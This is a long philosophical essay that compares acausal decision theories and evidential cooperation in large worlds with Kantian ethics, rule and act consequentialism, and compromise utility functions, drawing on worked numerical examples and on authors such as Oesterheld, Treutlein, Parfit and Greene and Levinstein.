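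A superrational player goes through similar steps. She considers sending D, supposes that everyone who thinks like her does the same, and sees that each of them would get $5 instead of $38. But she is reasoning about real people whose choices correlate with hers, whereas Kant imagines a law of nature that covers every rational agent, whether or not their choices are correlated.

This can change what she does. Suppose that 1,000 selfish borrowers reason alike, and that each can gain $100 by making a promise she won't keep. Lenders will stop trusting promises only if 50,000 people break them. If all 1,000 borrowers lie, each is $100 richer and can borrow again next year, so a superrational borrower lies. Kant's test forbids the lie, because she has to imagine a world in which everybody lies when it pays, and no lender in that world would believe her. The two methods would agree if 100,000 borrowers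 reasoned alike and each valued her future credit at more than $100.

The two methods also differ in why their advice applies to someone. For Kant, an imperative is hypothetical if it applies to a person because of some end she has chosen, and categorical if it applies to her because she has a rational will. "Send C" is hypothetical, since it is good advice only for players who want what the others' cooperation would bring. For the sadists, who play to win hours of torture, the same reasoning leads to more torture. Kant would condemn their game however well they coordinated, because he also held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means.

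New information also affects the two methods differently. A follower of EDT defects once the postal worker has told her that most of the others will defect. Someone applying Kant's test would not change her answer, because the news doesn't change the imaginary world in which everyone acts on her maxim. An updateless player is closer to Kant here, since she may still cooperate, but she does so for the sake of her expected payoff.

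Scholars disagree about how to read Kant's formula. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, stresses the words "at the same time". On her reading, the question is whether you can will your maxim and simultaneously will that it become a universal law. A player who hopes to collect $43 by defecting while the other 19 cooperate cannot do this, because her plan depends on their not doing what she does. This reading makes Kant's objection to free riding especially clear. A superrational egoist does not share that objection. She would be glad to be the only defector, but she cooperates because she doesn't think she can defect without others defecting too.

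Kant's dutiful person also has a different motive from the superrational player, who acts for the sake of $38. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thinks that when we act from duty, the prospect of a good result does not move us except to the extent that duty requires that result.

### Drescher's attempt to derive morality

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to base morality on acausal reasoning. Starting from Newcomb's problem, he argues that a person can rationally act for the sake of something that would be true if she acted that way, even if her act would not cause it. He then applies this to cooperation between people who reason alike. If I can help a stranger with little sacrifice, many other people are at some time able to do the same for me. Because we reason alike, my helping is correlated with theirs, so I have a reason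 to treat others as I would like them to treat me, even if I am an egoist. Drescher calls this deriving "ought" from "is".

He also thinks that people already take acausal considerations into account without an explicit theory of them. According to Oesterheld, Drescher suggests that lacking a theory leaves these intuitions vulnerable to arguments for defecting that only seem sound.

The step from Newcomb's problem to everyday life is doubtful. The predictor has modelled the agent's reasoning with great accuracy, whereas a stranger on the street may decide whether to help for different reasons. People on Earth also already have evidence about one another. Oesterheld notes that there are relatively few of them and that they usually meet again, so ordinary reciprocity can support cooperation. Egoists who have never heard of Newcomb's problem can sustain cooperation through a strategy such as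 tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

Oesterheld has two further objections, which would apply even if the correlations were strong. The first is that Drescher has not derived an "ought" from an "is", because his egoist starts with the "ought" that she should get what she wants. Drescher's argument is about how to get it. Oesterheld compares her to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, who would have been wise to act as if her goals were purely Catholic because her neighbours punished anyone who did not. Few philosophers would say that the Spanish egoist had discovered the foundations of Catholic morality.

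He supports this with two imaginary philosophers from an essay by Yudkowsky. One recommends selfishness, arguing that everybody is better off when people look after their own affairs and take the best-paid job. The other recommends altruism, arguing that kind people are happier and do better in the long run. The advocate of selfishness is the one who cares about other people. Drescher's egoist resembles the merchant who is honest only because it pays. Kant used a similar example of someone who does what duty requires but not from duty, and denied that such conduct has moral worth.

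Oesterheld's other objection is that superrationality gives an agent reason to help other superrational agents, but they are not the only beings who seem to matter. He imagines Alice, a follower of CDT who would defect even against her own copy. Her choices don't correlate usefully with a cooperator's, but her suffering still seems to matter. So does the suffering of young children and most or all animals, who do not reason superrationally, and of the many philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

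Drescher's view could cover some of these beings indirectly. If enough cooperators care about animals, someone who wants to further those cooperators' values has a reason to treat animals well. But a child or a dog would then matter only because some cooperator cared about them, and if none did, the argument would give no reason to help them. Kant has a related difficulty, since he thought that our duties concerning animals are really duties to ourselves. But his view covers Alice whatever she thinks about Newcomb's problem, because she is a rational being.

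### Readings that join Kant to consequentialism

Some philosophers think Kant's principle supports consequentialism rather than a morality of rules. If they are right, acausal reasoning could resemble Kant's and still lead to consequentialist values.

In *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?* (1997), R. M. Hare tentatively answers yes. He argues that if I will my maxim as a universal law, I will it for every situation of the same kind, including those in which I am on the receiving end. I therefore have to accept what I would suffer in each role along with what I would enjoy. Hare concludes that I can will only maxims that are best overall for everyone they affect, counting each person equally, and that this is utilitarianism. He finds support in Kant's remark that I should make other people's ends my own as far as I can.

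Kant himself opposed suicide, even to escape unbearable pain, and was strict about lying. Hare blames these views on Kant's puritanical upbringing and his assumption that maxims must be simple. "Preserve people's lives when that is in their interests" is more complicated than "Always preserve human life", but it is just as universal.

*Why Kant Could not Have Been a Utilitarian* (2005) objects that Kant's theory would not be utilitarian even if it gave all the same practical advice as utilitarianism. Kant bases moral commands on the contradiction in the will that a bad maxim involves, and such contradictions have no place in utilitarianism. He also treats the motive as part of any description of an act, whereas utilitarians commonly assess the two separately. Schroeder made a similar point about consequentializing.

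Even if Hare is right about Kant, his argument does not carry over to acausal decision theory, because it depends on imagining oneself in other people's roles. Suppose ten selfish farmers who reason alike live upstream of a village. Each can divert some water, which gives him 1 unit of utility and takes 5 from the villagers. The villagers can do nothing to the farmers in return. If all ten divert water, each farmer gains 1 unit and the villagers lose 50 in total. A farmer who followed Hare would imagine being a villager and leave the water alone. A farmer who follows EDT or FDT asks only what happens to him if all the farmers do as he does, so he diverts the water. He would have a reason to hold back if he thought somebody further upstream reasoned as he did, but only to protect his own water.

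Derek Parfit reached consequentialism from Kant in a different way. Parfit (2004) replaced the question "What could I will?" with "What could everyone will?" On this view, which he called Kantian Contractualism, we ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Parfit (2017) says that this change keeps what is valuable in Kant's formula, which many Kantians had given up as unworkable.

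Hooker (2021) sets out Parfit's argument in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*. What people can rationally will depends on their reasons, which include reasons of self-interest, reasons to favour friends and family, and impartial reasons. Parfit excludes the reason that an act is morally required, since the argument is supposed to establish what is required. Because a principle that everyone accepts, everywhere and for all time, will affect an immense number of people, Parfit thinks the impartial reasons for the best principles are strong enough that anyone could rationally will them, even someone who would personally lose out. He also argues that no other principles pass this test. The principles that pass are those of rule consequentialism, on which an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

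Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, disputes the claim about reasons, arguing that the people choosing principles may have decisive reasons to choose the kind of prohibitions on harming others that non-consequentialists defend. In *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?* (2014), Hooker also saw little realistic prospect that the two theories would converge, although he is a rule consequentialist himself. *Can There Be a Kantian Consequentialism?* (2009) argues that Parfit misrepresents Kant's project from the beginning.

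Parfit's argument needs a premise that acausal decision theories lack. He thinks everyone has impartial reasons, even people who don't care about strangers, because he bases reasons on what is valuable and not on what a person desires. A follower of EDT, FDT or UDT begins with her own utility function. If it gives no weight to strangers, choosing as if for a billion counterparts will not give them any.

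### What if everybody did that?

Acausal reasoning may be more useful to people who are already consequentialists, because it could help them avoid free riding. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein describe a voter, Molly, who thinks that Stephen, a candidate, would do more for people's welfare than his rival. Voting is inconvenient, and her vote is very unlikely to decide the election. If she counts only what her vote would cause, she may conclude that she should stay home, but if all of Stephen's supporters conclude this, he loses.

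Many people would ask Molly, "What if everybody did that?" In 1955, the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this question into the argument that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, no one ought to do it. Rule consequentialists try to respect this argument by judging acts by rules and rules by their results. Hooker has defended a version in which the right rules are those that would do the most good if about 90% of each new generation accepted them. He avoids 100% because rules for punishing and deterring wrongdoers would then seem to have drawbacks and no benefits.

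Greene and Levinstein think the 90% figure is arbitrary and that rule consequentialists are answering a different question from Molly's. She wants to know what it would take to do her part now, not what to teach the next generation.

The economist John Harsanyi had already approached the problem through decision theory in the 1970s. In one example, 1,000 utilitarians favour a measure that will pass only if all of them vote, and voting is a slight nuisance. An act utilitarian in Harsanyi's sense takes the others' behaviour as given. If she thinks each of the other 999 has an independent 99% chance of voting, the chance that they all will is about 1 in 23,000, so she votes only if the measure is worth more than about 23,000 times the nuisance. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians instead choose the best strategy on the assumption that all rule utilitarians will use the same one, so they all vote and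 the measure passes. Their assumption is close to Hofstadter's that similar reasoners choose alike, except that Harsanyi's voters already share a utilitarian aim.

Donald Regan proposed a different solution in 1980. In his example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, so neither has violated act utilitarianism, yet together they have produced 4 units less than they could have. Regan's cooperative utilitarian first finds out who else is willing to cooperate and how the people who aren't will behave. He then does his part in the best plan the cooperators can carry out together.

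Switching from CDT to EDT gives the same result in this case, without any need to identify cooperators. Let q be Whiff's probability that Poof will push. Under CDT, pushing is worth 10q and not pushing is worth 6(1 − q), so Whiff pushes only if q is above 0.375. Under EDT, suppose he thinks Poof will match him with probability m, whichever he chooses. Pushing is then worth 10m and not pushing is worth 6m, so he pushes if m is above zero.

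Greene and Levinstein's solution, generalized act consequentialism, combines an account of what is good with FDT. They reject CDT because Molly does not cause other people to vote. They reject EDT because it would make her sensitive to irrelevant correlations. If Stephen is likely to win only when an economic depression is already inevitable, then voting for him is evidence of a depression, even though it would not cause one. EDT also gives her no reason to vote if she is already certain that his other supporters will, whereas people who ask "What if everybody did that?" usually think that she should do her part anyway.

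One of their cases concerns Jimmy, who enjoys a cola made by LexCorp. The company runs a mine that is poisoning the people nearby, and will close it only if enough customers refuse to buy the drink. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a can gives each customer 1 unit of pleasure, that closing the mine would prevent 2 million units of harm, and that 400,000 customers would have to refuse. Jimmy expects far fewer refusals. Under CDT, he buys the can, because by refusing he would lose 1 unit of pleasure and almost certainly achieve nothing.

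Under generalized act consequentialism, the customer considers what would happen if every customer who uses his decision procedure, or a similar one, refused to buy the can. If 500,000 customers reason as he does, their refusal loses 500,000 units of pleasure but prevents 2 million units of harm, so he ought to refuse. If he were unsure whether the boycott would work, its chance of success would have to be more than one in four. But if only 10,000 customers reason as he does, their refusal would lose 10,000 units of pleasure and leave the mine open, so he may buy the can. Greene and Levinstein accept this, since the true answer to "What if everybody did that?" is sometimes that it would still be for the best.

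The theory does not require everyone to do the same thing. In another example, Umberto believes that about half the population reasons as he does and that there will be a catastrophe if more than a third of those people have children. He should have children only if his desire for them is among the strongest third in that group.

Much depends on which people count as similar to Jimmy. Greene and Levinstein represent this with a parameter that the ethicist can adjust to fit her moral convictions. They regard this as an advantage, because people who ask what would happen if "everybody" did something rarely mean literally everybody. But it weakens their complaint that 90% is arbitrary. It also means that the verdict may not come from the decision theory alone. If an ethicist sets the parameter at 500,000 because she already thinks Jimmy should refuse, her conviction has led to the result, and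 FDT is only a way of expressing it.

Harsanyi and Regan, like Greene and Levinstein, assume that the agent wants the best outcome, so an agent who cared only about not doing wrong herself would have no use for any of these proposals.

### Evidence of values from conduct

A person who votes when her vote won't matter, or refuses a can of cola when refusing will make no difference, acts as a believer in duty would, but she may not believe in duty. Greene and Levinstein point out that even a purely self-interested follower of FDT will avoid some kinds of free riding. A follower of FDT might also vote just because she wants a particular candidate in charge.

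Hofstadter's experiment shows that a single act can reveal little about motives. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. According to the account Oesterheld reprints, Hofstadter thought the cooperators he described had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about the smaller sum he could gain by cooperating. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

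Rule-like conduct is still some evidence of rule-based values, but the more common acausal reasoning is among consequentialists, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people who believe in a duty to vote do vote, compared with 30% of consequentialists who follow CDT and 80% of those who follow FDT. Suppose also that, before learning whether someone votes, we think she is equally likely to believe in the duty or to be a consequentialist. Learning that she votes raises the probability that she believes in the duty to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% if we know that all consequentialists follow CDT, but only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, if we know that they all follow FDT.

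Seeing what she does when the circumstances change would be more informative. In another of Greene and Levinstein's cases, visitors to a beach can take home a pretty pebble. One missing pebble does no harm, but thousands would ruin the beach. A generalized act consequentialist leaves the pebbles alone if many people like her will visit, but takes one if she learns that few ever will. In the earlier example of one lie that prevents five, an acausal consequentialist lies, while someone with a side constraint refuses. A visitor who would enjoy having a pebble but leaves it, knowing that hardly anyone else will ever come, may well be following a rule for its own sake. She might also value acting as she would want everyone to act, a preference that some economists think natural selection could favour.

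## Does cooperating with distant agents turn anyone into a utilitarian?

A person who takes part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) may spend much of her life on projects she doesn't care about, because she thinks distant agents are working on hers. Oesterheld calculates when such help is worthwhile in a simplified case where n agents all make the same choice. Each can produce b units of what she herself values, or c units of what each of k randomly chosen agents in the group values. If they all serve themselves, each gets b. If they all help, each expects to receive k gifts of c units, or kc in total. An agent should therefore help whenever kc exceeds b.

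Suppose b is 10, c is 3 and k is 4. She then gives up 10 units of what she wants to produce 3 units for each of four strangers. Her own values get no priority in this calculation, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. But she helps because she expects 12 units for herself instead of 10. If she learned that nobody else in the group reasoned as she did, she would go back to serving herself, whereas a utilitarian would keep helping the strangers.

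### One sum for everybody

Agents in a large universe want different things and have different opportunities, so it is rarely this clear how much each should do for the others. Oesterheld proposes that they should all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their utility functions.

To see why they should use the same sum, suppose that Ann and Bea live in different universes and reason alike. Each can produce either 10 units of utility for herself or 15 for the other. If each gives her own utility twice the weight of the other's, she values the first option at 20 and the second at 15, so she chooses the first and both end up with 10. If they weigh both utilities equally, each produces 15 for the other, and both end up with 15. They would also make this trade with a small enough bias toward themselves, but they would miss trades in which the recipient gains only slightly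 more than the giver loses.

Oesterheld was moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes gains in this way, but he had no proof. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) proves a version of the claim, assuming that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe. If all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one agent without harming another. If two agents maximise different weighted sums, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, provided that each can trade off one agent's utility against another's smoothly rather than only in jumps.

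The theorem requires everyone to use the same weights, but the weights don't have to be equal. If Ann and Bea both maximised a sum that counted Ann's utility a thousand times as heavily as Bea's, the outcome would still be Pareto optimal, but Bea would have no reason to agree to it.

Treutlein's assumption holds for total utilitarians but not for average utilitarians. It also fails for someone who wants at least one proof of a famous conjecture to exist somewhere and does not care about duplicates, because the value of her work depends on whether anyone else has found a proof. Agents with such aims can agree on which sum to maximize and still not know what to do. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which twenty people receive a letter. If exactly five reply, those five win a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody wins. If all twenty reason alike, their best strategy is for each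 to reply with probability 1/4, and even then exactly five reply only about 20% of the time.

### What Harsanyi's theorem contributes

Cooperators could combine their utility functions in some other way than by adding them up. Harsanyi gave a reason not to. Call the compromise function u\*, and suppose that it never ranks one gamble below another if every cooperator likes the first gamble at least as much. Suppose also that u\*, like the cooperators themselves, ranks gambles by expected utility. According to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, we can then write it as

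u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility function of cooperator i and none of the weights λᵢ is negative.

Suppose two cooperators instead try to maximise the utility of whoever ends up worse off. They can have 4 units each, or they can toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 units and the other nothing. Both prefer the toss, since each expects 5 units. But however the coin lands, somebody gets nothing, so under their rule the toss scores 0 and the safe option scores 4. They have to take the option they both like less. Under a weighted sum they would choose the toss, whatever the weights.

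Treutlein calls this result Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem, but it does not make anyone a utilitarian. Oesterheld points out that an agent can satisfy the theorem's condition by giving positive weight only to her own utility function. The theorem restricts the form of a compromise for people who already want one. In ECL, they want one because they expect distant agents to help them in return.

### Setting the weights

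Harsanyi proposed giving every utility function equal weight, but utility functions have no natural scale. If someone likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla, we can say that a slice of strawberry gives her 4 units and a slice of vanilla 1, or 400 and 100. She makes the same choices either way. But if we maximize the sum of her utility and that of someone who gets 1 unit from a slice of either, she gets all the cake when we use the larger numbers.

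One remedy is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome has value 0 and its best has value 1. Oesterheld objects that some cooperators would then do worse than if they had never joined. A millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes the same weight as her own would spend half her money on them and receive little in return. Oesterheld finds it more promising to rescale the functions to have the same variance, which under certain assumptions gives everyone equal voting power.

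Treutlein shows that this can also leave someone worse off. In his example (the names are mine), Carl can give up 1 unit so that Dora gains 3. Dora can't return the favour, because her only alternative to doing what is best for herself would cost her 1 unit and Carl 3. Their utilities vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so they get equal weight. The sum is highest if Carl gives up his unit and Dora does what is best for herself, which leaves Carl 1 unit worse off than without a compromise. If their units are comparable, a utilitarian in Carl's position would make the sacrifice, since Dora gains more than he loses. A participant in ECL would refuse, because he joins only if he expects to gain by his own values.

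Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob has diminishing returns within each universe, so x units spent on his goals in one universe give him a utility of √(2x). Without a compromise, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2.

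The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of Alice's and Bob's gains. Under it, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, while Bob spends about 3.15 on hers and keeps 1.85 for himself. She ends up with about 11.3 and he with about 3.8. Both then act as if they wanted to maximise her utility plus 1.92 times his.

Several sets of plausible conditions lead to this solution. Treutlein thinks it could therefore be a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot communicate choose because it stands out. One weakness is that the gains depend on what would have happened without a compromise, which is unclear when nobody has negotiated. Another is that some groups of cooperators could do better by leaving and compromising among themselves.

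One might question whether bargaining is the right model for ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a post that answers common objections to ECL, notes that parties to acausal trade usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, while participants in ECL do not. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. To judge what her choice indicates about a similar agent in a different situation, a participant has to consider what that agent would infer about her, which is much like imagining a negotiation.

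### When nobody knows who is out there

In Alice and Bob's case, both know what the other wants. Treutlein also models agents who are uncertain about this. Each agent has a type, made up of her values and her situation. If there are n agents, the expected utility of one whose type is t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t)

where the sum runs over all types t′, including t itself. Here p(t′ | t) is the probability she gives to any particular other agent having type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for an agent of type t. When n is very large, nearly everything she values comes from other agents, and she can ignore what she produces herself.

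Some of those other agents share her values. If everybody compromises, they too will produce less of what she values, which she has to count as a loss. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each cooperator gives up 2 units of what she values to produce 6 units of what the other type values. An agent who thinks that half of the others are of the other type expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 units per agent. If she thinks that only a fifth are, she expects 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4 units, so she should not take part. She expects to gain only if she thinks that more than a quarter of them are of the other type.

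Even if agents can adjust how much they give, the gains from compromise shrink quickly as they expect fewer others to be of the other type. Suppose that each agent has 1 unit of resources to divide between the two types' goals, and that x units produce √x units of utility. If each thinks that half of the others are of the other type, the best compromise is an even split, which gives each an expected 41% more utility than she would get without it. If each thinks the share is a quarter, everyone should give away only 10% and expects to gain about 5%. If each thinks it is a tenth, everyone should give away 1.2% and expects to gain 0.6%. Treutlein, using a term from Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease", because an agent who expects fewer partners also expects each of them to give less. The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when utility grows with the logarithm of resources.

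### A prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs

Oesterheld applies the compromise to a conflict on Earth. Two players can each cooperate (C) or defect (D), with these payoffs:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both players care only about their own payoffs, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose that player 1 accepts ECL and believes that her values and player 2's are equally common among cooperators elsewhere. She then gives both players' payoffs equal weight and compares the sums. If player 2 cooperates, the sum is 4 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. If he defects, the sums are 3 and 2. Cooperation is now better by her values in either case.

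Player 2 has never heard of ECL, so he defects and receives 3, while player 1 cooperates and receives 0. She accepts this because she takes her choice as evidence that distant agents are making similar sacrifices for her values. A utilitarian in her place would accept it because player 2's gain matters as much as her own. If player 1 learned that no cooperator anywhere shared player 2's values, she would stop counting his payoffs and defect, whereas the utilitarian would still cooperate.

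Weighting both players' payoffs equally does not make cooperation better in every prisoner's dilemma. If a lone cooperator received −2 instead of 0, the payoffs would sum to 1 when only one player cooperated, which is less than the 2 from mutual defection. Player 1 should then cooperate only if she thought there was more than a one in four chance that player 2 would too.

Repeated play changes her choice as well. If she cooperates no matter what player 2 does, he does best by always defecting. She prefers a sum of 4 to a sum of 3, so Oesterheld thinks she might punish his defections to some extent. But each time she punishes him by defecting too, the sum falls from 3 to 2, so she has less reason to punish than a tit-for-tat player in the ordinary game.

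### Preference utilitarianism

Player 1 behaves much like a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Oesterheld says his compromise is essentially a form of preference utilitarianism, and he considers whether cooperators should promote that view because it has similar results. He concludes that this is unlikely to be a top priority, since the compromise and preference utilitarianism can diverge widely.

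Under ECL, a cooperator gives weight only to the preferences of other cooperators. Preference utilitarians usually count far more beings, perhaps everything that can feel. Insects are so numerous that their preferences, if they have any, might dominate the total. Under ECL, an insect matters only if some cooperator cares about it, much as animals do on Drescher's account of morality.

A compromise also differs from utilitarianism in giving more weight to the values of agents with more power. Suppose a billionaire who wants opera houses compromises with a thousand beggars who want food, and she has 10,000 times the resources of each beggar. If weight is proportional to resources, opera houses get ten times as much weight as food, which most preference utilitarians would reject.

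A preference utilitarian who did not accept ECL would also see no reason to persuade others of it or to ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Oesterheld thinks these may be among the most valuable things a cooperator can do.

### Teaching people to care about results

Oesterheld does think that cooperators should spread one part of utilitarianism, its concern with consequences. Even distant cooperators who want humans to follow moral rules care about how often humans follow them, so they would want people on Earth to use resources where they achieve the most. But most donations go to comparatively ineffective charities. He therefore suggests promoting movements such as effective altruism, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, and perhaps letting people choose which outcomes to aim for.

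Oesterheld, who describes himself as primarily a utilitarian, also recommends promoting moral pluralism. He thinks that from the perspective of ECL it would be better if everyone adopted a mix of values, because the compromise includes many concerns, while people who think hard about ethics often settle on a single theory. Utilitarians care only about welfare, and most cooperators presumably care about other things too, so he thinks it would be good to persuade utilitarians to take those things into account. ECL may therefore lead utilitarians to act in less utilitarian ways.

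The two recommendations are compatible in principle, because someone can care about knowledge, fairness and happiness and look for the most effective way to promote all three. But they could conflict in practice. If many distant cooperators want humans to be honest, teaching people to judge acts by their results may improve their donations but also make them readier to lie when a lie seems useful. Nobody knows how much weight honesty has in the compromise, so we can't tell whether this would be an improvement.

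Following this advice doesn't show that a cooperator's own values have changed, because she encourages values in other people to serve her own. She also has less reason to campaign directly for her own values. Suppose she wants people to care more about suffering, and her civilisation already cares about it as much as cooperators do on average. Her campaign is then evidence that agents elsewhere who care less about suffering are campaigning for people to care less about it, and their campaigns may cancel out what hers achieves.

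### Acting on a goal and holding it

The egoist in Catholic Spain would stop behaving like a Catholic if she moved to a country where nobody cared about religion. A participant in ECL would likewise stop serving distant agents' values if she learned she was alone in the universe, whereas someone who had adopted those values as her own would continue.

Oesterheld uses this distinction when discussing AI systems. Developers could give an AI the compromise function as its goal, or give it an acausal decision theory and let it work out the compromise itself. He sees several advantages in the second approach, including that the AI could stop compromising if it found that no other agents exist. If ECL does not work at all, an AI built to value what aliens want would be much worse than one built to value what humans want.

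The distinction is less clear if an agent can rewrite her own values. Oesterheld says that we can view participants as switching to a new utility function because it benefits their current one. If the switch were permanent, she would actually hold the new goal, as the Spanish egoist might eventually talk herself into believing. This might protect her from the temptation to cut corners. But ECL requires only that she sincerely try to help, which she can do without changing her values. If she changed them permanently and ECL turned out to be a mistake, she would keep helping strangers and get nothing in return. Even a permanent switch would make her values utilitarian only if the cooperators' utility functions happened to add up to utilitarianism.

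### Shared norms instead of a shared sum

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects distant agents to converge on something more like ordinary morality. He thinks civilisations that cannot communicate can each ask which norms would be acceptable to beings who reflect on what such norms should be, and that moral philosophers have long been doing something close to this.

This can seem circular, because what each civilisation should support depends on what the others will support. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and suppose everyone will follow it if they can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". Then x can be proved in a few lines, without an infinite regress.

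His main examples concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. He thinks many civilisations would accept that nobody should cross such a boundary without consent, and that aliens should therefore get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. These norms are rules that limit what each civilisation may do. They do not require it to minimise the number of intrusions in the universe.

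A civilisation that maximised a weighted sum might act differently. Suppose it could take over another civilisation's moon, and that the owners would lose 10 units while everyone else gained 100. If the weights are equal, taking the moon increases the sum. Critch's norm forbids this unless the owners agree, which they might do if they were compensated.

Critch leaves open whether agents would value these norms for their own sake or for their effects. Agents who valued the norms only for their effects could be consequentialists who had found that rules work best. Critch does not argue at length that distant civilisations would choose norms about boundaries in particular. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically.

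### Do agents with different values choose alike?

Correlation with agents who share her values can give an agent reason not to cooperate. Suppose a million counterparts share Ann's values and a million share Bea's. Each cooperator gives up 1 unit of what she values to produce 3 units of what the other group values. If Ann's cooperating makes every counterpart one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10,000 more cooperators in each group. Her expected gain is 30,000 units from Bea's group, and her expected loss is 10,000 from her own. But if her choice makes each member of Bea's group only 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate, her expected gain falls to 3,000 units while her expected loss is still 10,000, so she should serve her own values instead.

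DiGiovanni thinks correlations plausibly do differ in this way, and supports this with a sketch of his own model of decision-making. He suspects ECL should not guide even superintelligent systems. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, first written in 2023, argues against using ECL to decide which causes to support. Its author now considers it superseded by an earlier piece of DiGiovanni's that makes the same case better.

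In 2017, Oesterheld considered the more extreme worry that our choices correlate only with those of near-copies, who would mostly share our values. He replied that agents with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory. This shows that correlation across values is possible, but not that it is strong. Two people can follow EDT and still respond to the argument for ECL in unrelated ways.

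A better reply, from Finnveden, is that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are. Oesterheld shows how such reasoning can carry over between agents with different aims. He imagines Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If Dennis defects on these grounds, another player, Dana, is more likely to reason in the same way and decide that everyone except Dana should cooperate.

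The reply works only if agents with different values actually decide for such general reasons. Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists nine ways in which participants may differ in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*:

- how common their values are among cooperators
- how much they have already invested in other priorities, and how willing they are to take risks
- how readily they think about cooperation in the first place
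- how much they know about other value systems
- how well others know theirs
- how easily others can benefit them
- how developed their civilisation is
- what expertise they have
- whether they are drawn towards or away from majority opinion

Someone with unpopular priorities may think about cooperation all the time, while someone in the majority never needs to. Their conclusions about ECL might then have different causes and so hardly correlate.

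Gloor thinks these differences make the compromise messy but do not prevent it. Agents can share a general method for choosing whom to help even if it leads them to act differently. For example, some might work on a goal that their values share with three others, while agents elsewhere form another group around a different goal.

But an agent can easily be wrong about which method she is following, a mistake Gloor calls "superrationalizing". He imagines Straightforwardists, who want what most cooperators want, and Complicatedists, whose aims are unusual and hard to serve. A Straightforwardist may decide that a rough effort to help popular causes is good enough, and expect everyone else to decide the same, which would benefit her a great deal. But she was content with a rough effort because her own values are popular, and a Complicatedist does not have that reason. Her choice is therefore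 evidence mainly of what other Straightforwardists will choose. Correlation could in this way be concentrated among agents with the same values, as DiGiovanni suspects.

How much of the compromise remains depends on the size of the difference and the number of kinds of values that exist. We can apply Finnveden's minimum guess of 10% for the relative strength of evidence across values to the earlier example, in which x units of resources produce √x units of utility. With two equally common types, each agent should give away about 1% of her resources, for an expected gain of 0.5%. With 100 other types, all equally common and each with its own aims, each agent should give away half of her resources, for an expected gain of 41%. If the figure were 1%, the same gain would require 10,000 other types.

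An agent might also still have reason to do favours that require very little of her. With two equally common types and a figure of 1%, she should give up 1 unit of what she values whenever this produces more than 100 units for the other type. If her choice were evidence only about agents with exactly her values, she would have no reason to compromise with anyone else. She could still use acausal reasoning to coordinate with agents who shared her aims, as when utilitarians who cannot communicate all have to decide whether to vote.

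## Are people who reason acausally more often consequentialists?

Someone who helps distant strangers because her doing so is evidence that they are helping her has not become a utilitarian. But people who accept acausal theories might hold consequentialist values more often than other people do. An altruist with many counterparts has more at stake under EDT than an egoist has, so she may be more willing to act on it. People who already care about the whole universe also have more reason to read about ECL. We would need data about actual people to know whether these influences are strong enough to notice.

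### What philosophers answered

In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) analysed the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, using answers from 931 faculty members, most of them at highly ranked departments. Of these, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, 25.9% deontology and 18.2% virtue ethics, which puts character first. On Newcomb's problem, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and 47.4% chose neither answer.

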